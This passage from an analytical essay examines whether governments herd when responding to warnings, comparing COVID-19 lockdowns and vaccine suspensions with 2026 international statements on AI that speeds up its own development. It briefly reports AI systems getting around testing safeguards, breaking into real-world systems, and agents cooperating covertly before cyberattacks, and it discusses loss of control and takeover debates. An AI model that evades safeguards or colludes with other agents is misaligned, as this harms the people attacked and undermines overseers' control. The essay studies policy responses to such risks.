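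Carney's quick reply to Støre shows that he had made up his mind beforehand, since nobody can assess a warning about AI in ten minutes. He had been interested in an international body since at least the lunch in Évian and has proposed one of his own to promote "technology stability", so Støre was offering him something close to what he already wanted. The speed of the reply is therefore not clear evidence that he followed Støre without looking, but it also doesn't show what evidence he had used to make up his mind.

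The signatories cited no tests of their own, only recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Some may have had evidence they left out, since a short diplomatic statement would not normally include it, and Canada and Singapore, for example, have AI safety institutes that may have advised their leaders. However, the signatories also asked for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation", which makes most sense if many of the signatories had neither.

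The leaders also left out AI that builds its own successors. The closest they came was the concern that AI could develop faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Aguirre, by contrast, wanted every country to halt work on recursive self-improvement. The leaders were probably responding to the summer's security incidents at least as much as to the acceleration warnings, and their signatures are very weak evidence of whether they believed that AI was speeding up its own development.

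Much of what governments heard that week was based on the same incidents. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face hack. Two days later Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the UN Security Council and called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Amodei had also used the hack in his essay. An official who treated the essay, the panel's warning, the leaders' call and the briefing as four separate warnings would have counted much of the same evidence four times.

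### Who stayed out, and what changed in Paris

Stanciuc's article on the September call lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the major AI powers that had not signed it. Seven weeks later, three of the six signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This text came out of a meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers that Macron hosted on 9 November, partly by video. It lists the September call and the Security Council meeting among the efforts it builds on.

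Reports of who signed in Paris also differ. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine of each. The nine countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not sign.

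| Government | September call | Paris Call | Stated or likely reason for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No, though its treasury secretary took part | Rivalry with China, opposition to international control |
| China | No | No | Unclear |
| India | No | No | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Had plans for its own agreement |
| France | Not by 22 September | Yes, as host | Probably its own initiatives |
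| Japan | No | Yes | Unclear |

Other governments could easily have misread Britain's absence in September as a sign that British testers were not worried. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. He may have thought that signing a call the United States opposed would make him a less useful broker. If so, he had changed his mind by November, when Britain signed the Paris Call without the United States.

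France also had its own ambitions. It had asked the Security Council to take up AI and security, and it may have preferred bringing countries together in Paris to being one signatory on a Nordic list. The explanation for Japan is more speculative. The signatories in Paris acknowledged the Hiroshima process, an earlier AI effort that Japan launched as G7 chair, and Japan may have found it easier to support a text that built on its own work. All three governments may have agreed with the September call but wanted a different forum.

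There is no sign that any government stayed out because Trump had dismissed the warnings. Twenty countries signed on 21 September, a week after he called the warnings a hoax, including close American allies such as Canada, Germany and Australia. Britain and Japan then moved away from the American position. If anything, his dismissal seems to have encouraged other leaders to organise. Støre said he had heard Trump say that only beating China mattered, and contrasted him with leaders prepared to "take responsibility".

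China and India are harder to judge because neither government seems to have explained its response to the call. Garekar writes that China is pursuing its own approach to governing AI, which could explain why it did not join an initiative led by Western governments. Another possible motive is that a country trying to catch up would be wary of rules that might preserve the leaders' advantage.

### Imitation or open coordination?

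The September signatories exchanged messages, agreed on a text and published it together, so most had committed before there was a public list to follow. In the cascade model, by contrast, governments decide one after another.

Governments also had a reason to act together that did not depend on inferring the danger from each other's choices, a kind of motive the basic cascade model leaves out. A country that imposes strict tests by itself may lose AI companies to its neighbours, and one small country's rules would hardly affect developers in California. If many countries impose the same tests, each loses less and the developers are more likely to comply. Even a government that had studied the danger for years and reached a firm view would want to know which other countries were joining before it signed.

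The organisers' actions are therefore better described as open coordination. Støre, Carney, Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, all had views on AI governance and were discussing how to pursue them. The American dismissal and the Hugging Face hack affected them all at about the same time, which explains much of the timing without imitation.

This is less certain for the other signatories. No public account like the *Journal*'s exists for Moldova, Kenya or Bahrain. Some of these governments may have signed because Germany and Canada had agreed to, without looking into the matter further. A joint statement also spares each leader the embarrassment of being the only one to take seriously a warning that later proves false. Italian officials admitted to such a motive in March 2021. No signatory appears to have done so in this case, but few would have had occasion to.

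Whatever the governments' reasons for signing, their signatures are little evidence of the danger because signing required so little of them. Suppose a government will sign such a statement if it sees even a 1% chance that the warning is true. If its initial estimate is 10%, it will still sign after three reassuring signals, which lower the estimate to 1.4%, and will refuse only after a fourth. A call for testing and for "exploring" an institution resembles the halfway option in Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, which everyone chooses regardless of what they know.

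A government that counted the list as 20 separate warnings would make the same mistake as Eyster and Rabin's naive followers. The strength of the summer's evidence is debatable, but the number of signatures adds almost nothing to it.

Later events offer a weak test of whether the September call spread by imitation. Imitation tends to build on itself, so the call should have kept gaining supporters if it spread that way. The list grew little, if at all, in the days after it appeared, and only five of the original 20 countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) also signed in Paris. The two texts are not fully comparable, though, because the Paris meeting was smaller, its text contains more specific commitments, and some governments may not have had the chance to sign.

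The governments that did nothing are a bigger gap in the evidence. According to the published lists, roughly 170 of the UN's 193 members had signed neither text. Many had probably not been asked, or had more pressing problems, but some may have been reassured by their neighbours' silence or by American confidence. The lists would not show an inaction cascade of this kind, so the open coordination in September does not rule out governments following one another elsewhere.

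### Statements and binding measures

Leaders issued many statements in 2026 but made very few rules.

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| June | US executive order on government review of new models | Companies choose whether to take part |
| June | US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding, lifted on 30 June |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | None |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary |
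| 9 November | Paris Call | No penalties or deadlines |

The only binding measure, the American ban on foreign access, came three months before the September warnings and seems to have concerned cybersecurity or the company itself, so it doesn't count as a response to the claim that AI was accelerating its own development.

The Paris Call comes closest to addressing that claim. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models "including during training and internal use". Internal use matters most for acceleration. The signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings, share information about serious incidents and offer whistleblowers confidential channels. If governments carry this out, they will have more evidence of their own when the next warning comes. But CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and the signatories did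 not agree on shared limits to acceptable risk.

By early December 2026, no national government appears to have enacted a binding limit on AI development in response to the warnings. The EU's AI law was in place before June, so it does not count as a response. An action cascade requires some governments to adopt restrictions that others then copy, so none occurred. A cascade of statements is possible in principle, but it would do much less harm if the warning were false.

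The shared lack of binding measures is consistent with an inaction cascade, but it also has more ordinary explanations. Only 12 weeks had passed since Amodei's essay, and legislatures rarely pass major laws that quickly. Governments also lacked suitable powers. Health ministers could suspend a vaccine in an afternoon because they already had the authority, whereas American officials who wanted to restrict an AI model in June had to use a law written for exports. By mid-September, Congress had discussed several proposals, including a ban on superintelligent AI, but was too divided to have firm plans for any of them.

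The American position could still change. The White House accord left room for future "laws or regulations", and officials were considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If they did, foreign governments would have a binding American rule to follow for the first time, but it would still be hard for them to tell whether the rule reflected new evidence or domestic politics.

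Governments that want to act on the warnings also have to decide what would justify a restriction. The leaders who signed in September wanted states to meet once AI models crossed capability thresholds, but they did not specify the thresholds, and the Paris signatories did not settle the question in November.

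## What the cases share and how far they carry over to AI

The cases from COVID-19 and AI regulation differ in who had evidence, how much of it others could see, and how quickly governments followed one another or changed course.

| Case | Who had private signals | What others could see | How fast others followed | Public assessor | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns, March 2020 | Few governments; most read the same reports | Decisions and case counts, little reasoning | About 80% of OECD countries within two weeks | WHO, in favour of several measures | Slow, in stages |
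| Travel bans, early 2020 | China; few others | Mostly decisions | About 40% of WHO members within a month | WHO, against | Slow |
| AstraZeneca suspensions, March 2021 | Countries with cases of their own, such as Germany | Decisions and most reasons | 17 of 27 EU states within nine days | EMA, against stopping | Within about a day of the EMA's opinion in most countries |
| Omicron travel bans, November 2021 | South Africa and Botswana, which published their findings | Decisions and reasons | Days | WHO | Weeks |
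| ChatGPT block, 2023 | Italy's regulator | Decision and reasons | Nobody copied the block | None at first, then a joint task force | Four weeks |
| DeepSeek restrictions, 2025 | South Korea and perhaps Australia, from their own analyses | Decisions and some reasons | Several governments within three weeks | None | Partial in South Korea, none in Italy by March 2026 |
| Statements on AI, autumn 2026 | AI companies, American and British testers | Joint texts with brief reasons | 20 countries on one day | None with full access to developers | Nothing binding to reverse |

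In most of these cases the followers had little private evidence, so they could not have wasted much of it by following others. The basic model, in which everyone's evidence is equally good, fits these cases poorly.

Secrecy doesn't explain how fast governments followed, either. The AstraZeneca suspensions spread faster than the early travel bans, even though Germany had published its case numbers while most governments that restricted travel from China had explained very little. The followers were either reacting directly to the German cases or copying for some reason other than to learn.

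### A test for a cascade

Four signs would suggest that governments are in a cascade and did not each reach the same conclusion independently.

1. A government acts at a time that its own evidence does not explain.
2. Officials give other governments' decisions as a reason.
3. The outcome depends on who moved first.
4. Governments reverse quickly when public evidence arrives.

The third sign is the most distinctive, because in a cascade the same evidence can lead to opposite results. Suppose that 14 of 21 governments receive an alarming signal and seven receive a calm one, with the same accuracy and stakes as in the earlier worked example. Given all 21 signals, the danger is 93% likely to be real. But if the governments decide in random order, all but the first few end up in a cascade of inaction about 28% of the time. If each government followed only its own signal, 14 would act regardless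 of the order.

Nobody can rerun history in a different order, but one possible substitute is a case where a government ignored an early mover and then followed a more prominent one.

Governments that reason well will respond to strong evidence whether or not they copied one another, so their response to weak evidence reveals more about copying than a quick reversal does. In the worked example, a weakly reassuring study should split an action cascade, because governments with calm signals would drop their restrictions and those with alarming ones would keep them. If every government reverses within hours, the evidence was probably very strong, or the governments had agreed beforehand to accept somebody's verdict.

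A government that copies others to avoid blame can also show all four signs, even if its officials think there is no danger. The test therefore also needs to cover whether the officials who followed came to believe in the danger, which outsiders can rarely find out.

### What the test shows in each case

Italy's suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine shows all four signs. When Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using the vaccine altogether on 11 March 2021, Italy suspended only one batch of 500,000 doses, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19 in Italy* (2021). Around the same time, it approved the vaccine for people over 65. The Local's *Italy suspends use of AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clot concerns* (2021) reports that Italy suspended the vaccine completely only after its health minister had talked to colleagues in Germany, France and Spain. Italy therefore followed Germany rather than the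 Nordic countries, though the German cases were also new evidence. Its official notice cited other countries, and it resumed vaccination the day after the EMA's opinion.

Even so, this was probably not a cascade, because Italian officials seem to have thought the vaccine safe. One blamed the suspension on an "emotional situation" that had begun in Germany. According to *Europe’s Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science*, governments feared seeming incautious and wanted a united front. For most of the smaller countries that suspended the vaccine, there is too little evidence of officials' reasons to judge whether a cascade occurred.

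The lockdowns of March 2020 clearly show only the first sign. Some countries closed schools before they had a single case, and neighbours' policies predicted closures better than a country's own deaths did. But *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that national pandemic plans already included school closures, so governments with similar plans could have acted alike without copying anyone. *The global viralization of policies* found that countries with well-prepared health systems closed their schools later. Perhaps they trusted their own judgement more, as cascade theory would suggest, but they also had less need to close. The slow reopening counts against a cascade, because rational followers should change course easily. Governments probably followed one another, but the test doesn't show that they were in a cascade.

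Border closures were not in the pandemic plans, so their spread suggests copying more strongly. But the first sign of a cascade is weak evidence here, because a travel ban is supposed to come before a country has cases. Governments that explained themselves to the WHO mostly cited their own weak health systems, not other countries' bans. They also did not reverse the closures quickly. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* counts 154 complete closures at the peak in spring 2020, more than 130 between April and June, and still 50 in December. On balance, this looks more like caution and domestic politics than a cascade.

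The test is inconclusive for the Omicron bans, since every government had the same news within a day and the bans ended mainly because the variant had spread everywhere. It is also inconclusive for DeepSeek, because officials cited their own reasons and no reassuring public evidence arrived that could have shown how firmly they held their views. Italy's ChatGPT block did not start an action cascade. Other European regulators could see both the order and the reasons for it, and none copied it.

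The leaders who signed the call of September 2026 published it together, so there was no order of decisions to examine. One of its organisers, Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, had explained his reasoning five days earlier in an interview with Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* ("AI warnings have made Støre telephone abroad", 2026). He said his government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. He was reacting to the AI companies' own warnings, which reached every government, and consulting other leaders at the same time. That fits a common shock followed by open coordination.

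Herding is hardest to test for when governments do nothing. A government that never acts has no date of action to compare with its evidence, and it usually gives no reasons. This applies to the inaction of February 2020 and to the roughly 170 countries that signed neither statement on AI in autumn 2026. The test can therefore barely detect one of the two errors governments could make together, which is failing to act when they should.

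Better data would help with the other cases. *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science*, a review of 39 studies of how health policies spread, found that only five discussed scientific evidence. None tested how evidence affected the different ways governments influence each other. The first sign requires a record of what each government knew when it decided, and researchers have rarely collected one.

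### The debate over COVID-19 as a guide to AI

People who worry about AI began drawing lessons from the pandemic almost immediately. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, asked what it implied for a "slow takeoff", a scenario in which AI transforms the world over years instead of days or weeks. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth averaging about 19% a year for four years, several times the usual rate.

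A slow takeoff should give governments time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. Krakovna (2020) argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that the pandemic had offered the same three advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had lived through SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing, but most did neither. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the disease as no worse than flu.

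Her point about agreement is the most relevant to herding. Responding in time meant acting before there was a consensus, so those who acted first risked looking hysterical, while those who dismissed the danger looked prudent. She expected the same with AI and concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that governments had handled the pandemic badly but doubted that the failure would carry over to AI. He expected the causes of dangerous AI behaviour to change little as systems improved, whereas the pandemic had created new problems, such as worldwide shortages. He partly withdrew this point after another commenter noted that governments had also failed at familiar tasks. His other two objections are stronger. The first is that institutions took about two months to respond to the virus,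 and a slow takeoff would give them years. The second is that the aim with AI is to prevent a dangerous system from ever operating, so the fair comparison is with what governments did to prevent pandemics before COVID-19.

Shah recognised a weakness in his point about time. A slow takeoff may never produce the sense of crisis that made governments act in March 2020, and having several years is of little use if no decision ever seems urgent.

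Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one, because the virus appeared suddenly and it took months of careful analysis to establish that it was worse than seasonal flu. He expected AI, by contrast, to be doing much of the world's work before it became dangerous, so its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna replied that experts had warned about epidemics for years, so they had not come out of nowhere. She also doubted that visible benefits would make people expect danger, and suggested that someone with a household robot might conclude that fears of a takeover were overblown.

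Events since then partly support both. By autumn 2026 AI was prominent enough for national leaders to argue about it in public, as Barnett expected. But President Trump dismissed the warnings by saying that robots would not take over the world, which is close to the reaction Krakovna had imagined. The acceleration is also much less visible than cars, because it happens inside a few laboratories.

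Krakovna conceded that the comparison was uncertain. She thought the response during 2020 best matched a takeoff lasting months, while the lack of preparation before 2020 best matched a slow one. In June 2026 Anthropic warned of a breakthrough perhaps two years away, which lies between the two. If the company is right about the timing, the "lost month" of February 2020 is a more relevant precedent than it was for the scenario she originally considered.

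Her later examples point in different directions. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas. Several countries banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, and that smaller AI disasters could prepare them for larger ones. This hope conflicts somewhat with her criticism of the travel bans, because governments had learned to act quickly but not necessarily to choose the right measure.

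The pandemic is also only one case, which makes it weak evidence about the range of possible outcomes. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post that drew on the whole pandemic, predicted a middling result for AI, with partial solutions and a lot of politics. A commenter objected that if most possible outcomes are catastrophic, the middling one is catastrophic too. The events of 2020 are evidence about how governments behave, but they can't show how much room for error AI will leave.

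### Where AI acceleration differs from a pandemic

Officials who misjudge how fast an epidemic is growing soon find out. An official who thinks infections double every six days expects a fivefold rise in two weeks. If they actually double every three days, the rise is 25-fold, and hospitals notice the difference.

A wrong belief about AI could last much longer. Under Cotra's simple model, a laboratory that doubled its researchers' effective labour would progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, so after six months it would be only five to eight weeks ahead of its old trend. A delayed product launch could hide that lead completely. If the effect compounds, it will eventually become obvious, but by then governments may have little time left to respond.

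The contrast is less sharp for policies than for dangers. Governments quickly learned from hospital admissions that the virus was serious, but not whether closing schools was worth the harm, which researchers still debate. Governments also get some feedback on AI from accidents and misuse, such as the Hugging Face hack. But a hack is evidence about security and control, and officials could take it seriously without learning whether AI was speeding up its own development.

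A second difference is that only a few countries matter in AI, whereas every government eventually had patients of its own in the pandemic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows these two countries accounting for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

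One dismissal from Washington can therefore outweigh twenty alarms from elsewhere, for two reasons. The first is that Washington may know more. Suppose an American assessment is right nine times in ten. If it is reassuring, it lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 1.2%, and it would take four independent alarms of the usual quality to bring it back above 10%. Twenty alarms that all repeat one company's report count as only one, and raise the probability to just 2.4%.

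A shared verdict that comes early can have a large effect even if it is less accurate than people's own judgement. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models people who judge online posts in turn after seeing the same AI-generated credibility rating. In the model, even a less accurate rating influences when a cascade starts and which way it goes.

This assumes that the verdict depends on evidence. Trump's dismissal mixed claims about the danger with the argument about China, so it is a poor guide to what American testers had found. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also accepted the need for some regulation and argued that winning the race would help address the risks.

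Washington's dismissal also matters because others can achieve little without the United States. Suppose that acting costs *c*, that a real danger would cause harm *D*, and that a restriction prevents a share *s* of that harm. Acting is then worthwhile if

*P* > *c* / (*sD*).

If *D* is ten times *c* and a restriction prevents all the harm, the threshold is 10%, as in the worked example. Suppose every country except the United States and China restricts AI development, and the harm they prevent is proportional to their share of computing power, which is 18%. The threshold rises to 56%. If the United States joins them, it falls to 11%.

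Proportionality is a crude assumption. A coalition without the two leaders might prevent even less, since it has hardly any frontier laboratories in its territory. It might prevent more if it could use its markets and its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. Still, the calculation shows how an American refusal could keep dozens of governments from acting without misleading any of them about the danger, and from outside the result would look just like an inaction cascade.

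Rivalry has the opposite effect on the leaders that it had in the pandemic. A country that locked down alone in March 2020 still protected many of its own people. If one AI power slows down alone, it gives up part of its lead, and its rival may create the same danger anyway. So each has a reason to wait for the other, even if both believe the warning.

### Overreaction or inaction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, make a detailed case against drastic government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts something before harm has appeared, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They expect such measures to escalate because rivals can match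 the best models within months. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would first have to control which models companies release, then who may use them, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish.

Kapoor and Narayanan's historical example is encryption software. The American government restricted its export, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also explain why governments might prefer the wrong kind of measure. An executive order against a few companies is quick and morally satisfying, while protecting hospitals and power grids from attack requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies.

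The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that estimates of the danger from AI deserve little trust, because a sound probability needs either a record of similar past events or a precise model, and AI risk has neither. Experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The paper also argues that feedback will arrive in time. Automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years, and although anyone could download these tools, they helped defenders most.

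Those who fear inaction more than needless restriction disagree with all of this. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. If that is right, the past is a poor guide, and societies may not have time to adapt after the first serious harm. A needless restriction slows growth and limits some freedom, but a government can lift it, whereas losing control of an AI system may be permanent. On this view, one would expect governments to act as they did in Krakovna's account of early 2020, waiting for a consensus that forms too late, and to have less feedback to correct them than they had then.

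The argument that restrictions must escalate is weaker for acceleration than for misuse, because a limit on how AI companies use their own models for research would apply to a handful of laboratories rather than to everyone who might download a model. Advanced chips also come fairly close to being a physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, although Kapoor and Narayanan also say that AI has no comparable bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. But smuggling weakens this bottleneck. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

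Their objection to probabilities is stronger. If nobody can say whether the danger is 1% or 50% likely, a government can't use threshold calculations to decide what to do, only to see how the answer changes with the assumptions. But a government that declines to estimate still has to choose, because doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is unlikely enough or a restriction would achieve too little.

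The two sides may also mean different things by "the more likely error". In the worked example, with a 10% prior probability of danger, 26% of all cascades are needless restrictions and only 3% are failures to act on a real danger. But each failure to act is nine times as harmful, so the two errors do equal damage on average. Someone could believe without contradiction that governments will overreact more often but that inaction is the greater worry.

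Believing in the danger does not settle what to do about it. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the view that AI resembles earlier inventions, but it also opposes slowing down, because adversaries would continue to improve their offensive capabilities. It accepts both the dangers that one side expects and the serious drawbacks of restraint that the other side emphasises.

Whether governments are more likely to do too much or too little probably depends on the measure. They can easily overuse measures that require little sacrifice, such as banning a foreign chatbot from official computers, because even a faint suspicion justifies them and each new ban makes the next look normal. But the countries that could impose binding limits on frontier development have the most to lose from acting alone, and feedback is slow. If the danger is real, inaction is currently the more likely error with such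 limits. The absence of any in 2026 is consistent with that, although a few months is a short time to judge by.

A visible disaster could change this quickly. Garekar thinks major AI safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident. In March 2020, governments that had done very little for weeks closed schools and workplaces within days, using measures already in their plans. Few governments have a comparable plan for AI, so after an incident they might well copy the first country to announce a measure, even if it had nothing to do with acceleration.

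## Ways to keep governments' judgements independent

Remedies for cascades can change the order in which governments decide, how much of each other's evidence they see, or how often they reconsider. Nobody seems to have tested these remedies on governments facing an AI acceleration warning, so the evidence comes mostly from earnings forecasts, elections and the cascade model.

### Assessing the warning before looking at others

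The most direct remedy is for each government to write down its own assessment before it sees anyone else's. Its evidence then reaches the others even if it later decides to follow them.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this idea on Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Users could normally see earlier forecasts. In 2015 the researchers hid these from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks, collected a "blind" forecast, then revealed the earlier forecasts and let users revise their own. The average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised one for ten of the 13 stocks in the pilot, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. If neither method were better, a result this lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. Estimize switched to blind forecasting that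 November. According to WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the site's consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users could not see other forecasts, and 57% of the time when they could.

Seeing other forecasts made individual users more accurate, but the average forecast got worse because users gave less weight to what they alone knew, so early mistakes persisted instead of cancelling out. Users deferred most to a few influential forecasters, who were no more accurate than the rest.

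A government that cares only about its own decision has good reason to see what others have concluded before it decides. A sealed procedure would let governments form independent judgements and still see each other's before deciding. National institutes would send their assessments to a secretariat by a deadline, and the secretariat would release them all at once. In the worked example from the cascade model, 29% of cascades are wrong however many governments join. Pooling three sealed assessments would give the wrong answer 26% of the time, pooling five 21% and pooling ten 14%. A few participants would be enough to improve on a cascade, provided that their evidence is independent.

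Unlike governments, Estimize users earned points for accurately predicting a number that soon became public. Researchers disagree about whether seeing other people's answers generally makes a group's answers worse. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes the view that it can ground people's guesses and make them more accurate. This seems most likely where people know little, as most governments do about AI acceleration. A sealed procedure would preserve the evidence governments have but wouldn't add to it, and it would take as long as its slowest participant.

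A sealed assessment would not have prevented Italy's vaccine suspension in 2021, because officials there seem to have thought the vaccine safe and suspended it anyway. The assessment would at least have left a record that the decision differed from the advice.

### Letting the best-informed speak last

When governments decide in turn, the order matters. American states vote on different dates to choose parties' presidential candidates, so late voters know the early results. Knight and Schiff (2010), in *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, used daily polls from 2004 to estimate how much voters learned from earlier states. John Kerry gained support after unexpectedly good early results, partly at Howard Dean's expense, and early voters had up to five times as much influence as late ones. The estimate was up to 20 times in a draft (Knight and Schiff, 2007), so it depends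 heavily on the statistical model. Simulations in the draft suggested that the race would have been closer if every state had voted on the same day.

Some courts and committees keep their members' judgements independent by having junior members speak first, before they know what their seniors think. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 AD, prescribes this order for capital trials. There is little direct evidence that the practice improves decisions, but the cascade model shows how it could.

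Suppose that one government's assessments are right 80% of the time and every other government's are right two-thirds of the time. If the better-informed government decides first, the others all follow it and are also right 80% of the time. If it decides after some of the others have started a cascade, its evidence is strong enough for it to go against them. That makes the governments after it consult their own evidence again, and in the long run they are right 85% of the time. But the governments that decided before it were right at most 71% of the time, and would have done better to follow it. Having the better-informed government decide later therefore helps only if many governments have yet to decide.

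In AI, the United States and Britain would have to withhold their judgements until other governments had recorded theirs. If those governments have almost no evidence, the delay gains very little. Sealed assessments avoid the delay because no government has to go first.

Independence can also make it harder to agree on a policy. Deltas, Herrera and Polborn (2016) studied the US presidential primaries of both major parties from 2000 to 2012 and found that voting in sequence helps later voters avoid splitting their support among similar candidates, but can lead them to unite behind a weak one. Governments that each write their own AI rules could similarly end up with incompatible regimes and little influence over developers. They can avoid this by negotiating a joint response after each has made its own assessment of the danger.

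### Publishing the evidence and the doubt

Publishing a government's probability estimate can reveal evidence that its decision hides. In the worked example, the third government follows the first two whatever its own signal. If it also published its estimate of the danger, that estimate would be 36% after an alarm and 12% after a calm signal. The fourth government could then work out which signal the third had received, and evidence would keep accumulating even while every government made the same choice.

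Governments can learn from each other's estimates only if those estimates are honest, and knowing each government's starting point helps. A ministry that reports a 30% chance of danger may have alarming test results or may have been worried beforehand. If it says that a test raised its estimate from 10% to 18%, others know that the test doubled the odds and can apply the same factor to their own odds. If each government also reported its own test findings separately from what it learned abroad, this would keep others from counting the same evidence twice.

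Security limits how much governments can publish. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should state their purpose and methods clearly but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. Some governments disclose much less. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to release it. Without seeing it, officials abroad who learn that a model passed or failed will struggle to tell what the result means.

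An assessment published early can also discourage other governments from using their own evidence. Da and Huang conclude that more public information may not always improve a group's decisions. Except in an emergency, governments could publish their evidence and still keep their judgements independent by waiting until the others have recorded a view.

### Smaller steps and expiry dates

If a government can only impose a ban or do nothing, its choice reveals little of what it believes. Graded measures can reveal more, but only if their thresholds separate the beliefs it might hold. Suppose that the third government would impose reporting duties above a 10% probability of danger and limit the use of AI for AI research above 25%. It would then take the stricter step at 36% and the milder one at 12%, so others could infer its signal. If the stricter step began at 40%, it would choose reporting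 duties either way, so others would learn nothing. Adding one popular halfway measure can therefore make matters worse, as the earlier examples with three options showed.

IFP proposes that officials specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help opposing camps compromise, because some of them disagree mainly about how much AI research will speed up. Someone who doubts that a threshold will be reached loses little by agreeing to it.

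A threshold makes a government's response depend on a measurement instead of on what its neighbours do. But developers supply most of the measurements. Governments that copy one another's thresholds could also still make the same mistake, and a badly chosen threshold might even look more scientific than a ban.

Expiry dates make governments reconsider their restrictions, which they seldom do in a cascade. If a restriction lapses after six months, its supporters have to argue for keeping it. If several countries' restrictions lapse on the same day, no minister has to be the first to relax them. Expiry dates might have helped during the pandemic, when governments followed one another in imposing restrictions but not in lifting them.

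However, there is little evidence that expiry dates help. Researchers found no benefit from Hong Kong's repeated extensions of its border restrictions. An expiry date ensures that officials make a decision, but they can do so without examining new evidence. Requiring a fresh assessment before each renewal would make them more likely to examine it, but would also create more work for a small number of experts and uncertainty for companies.

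A government that has taken no action has no measure that can expire, but it could schedule a review of the warning and publish whether anyone had examined it. Other governments would then be less likely to take its silence as a sign that it had assessed the warning and found little cause for concern. Such reviews would cost little and would directly address cascades of inaction.

### Several assessors or one

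Sealed assessments and scheduled reviews achieve little if governments have no evidence to report. For most countries, shared testing is the most realistic way to get evidence that does not come from an AI company.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guide to good practice, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's capabilities.

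The network has carried out three joint testing exercises, the third on AI agents. UK AISI does not name the United States among the participants in the third. But the American institute, CAISI, hosted a network meeting in December 2025, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. The exercises were meant to improve methods for testing models and agents, and did not cover the pace of research inside a laboratory. IFP wants the institutes to work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technology for verifying what developers do.

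Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they also make institutes more likely to share a mistake. Suppose five institutes each judge a danger correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Now suppose they use the same method, which misleads all of them in one case out of ten, while each is still right 80% of the time overall and their other errors remain independent. The majority is then right only 89% of the time, and adding more institutes could not raise this above 90%.

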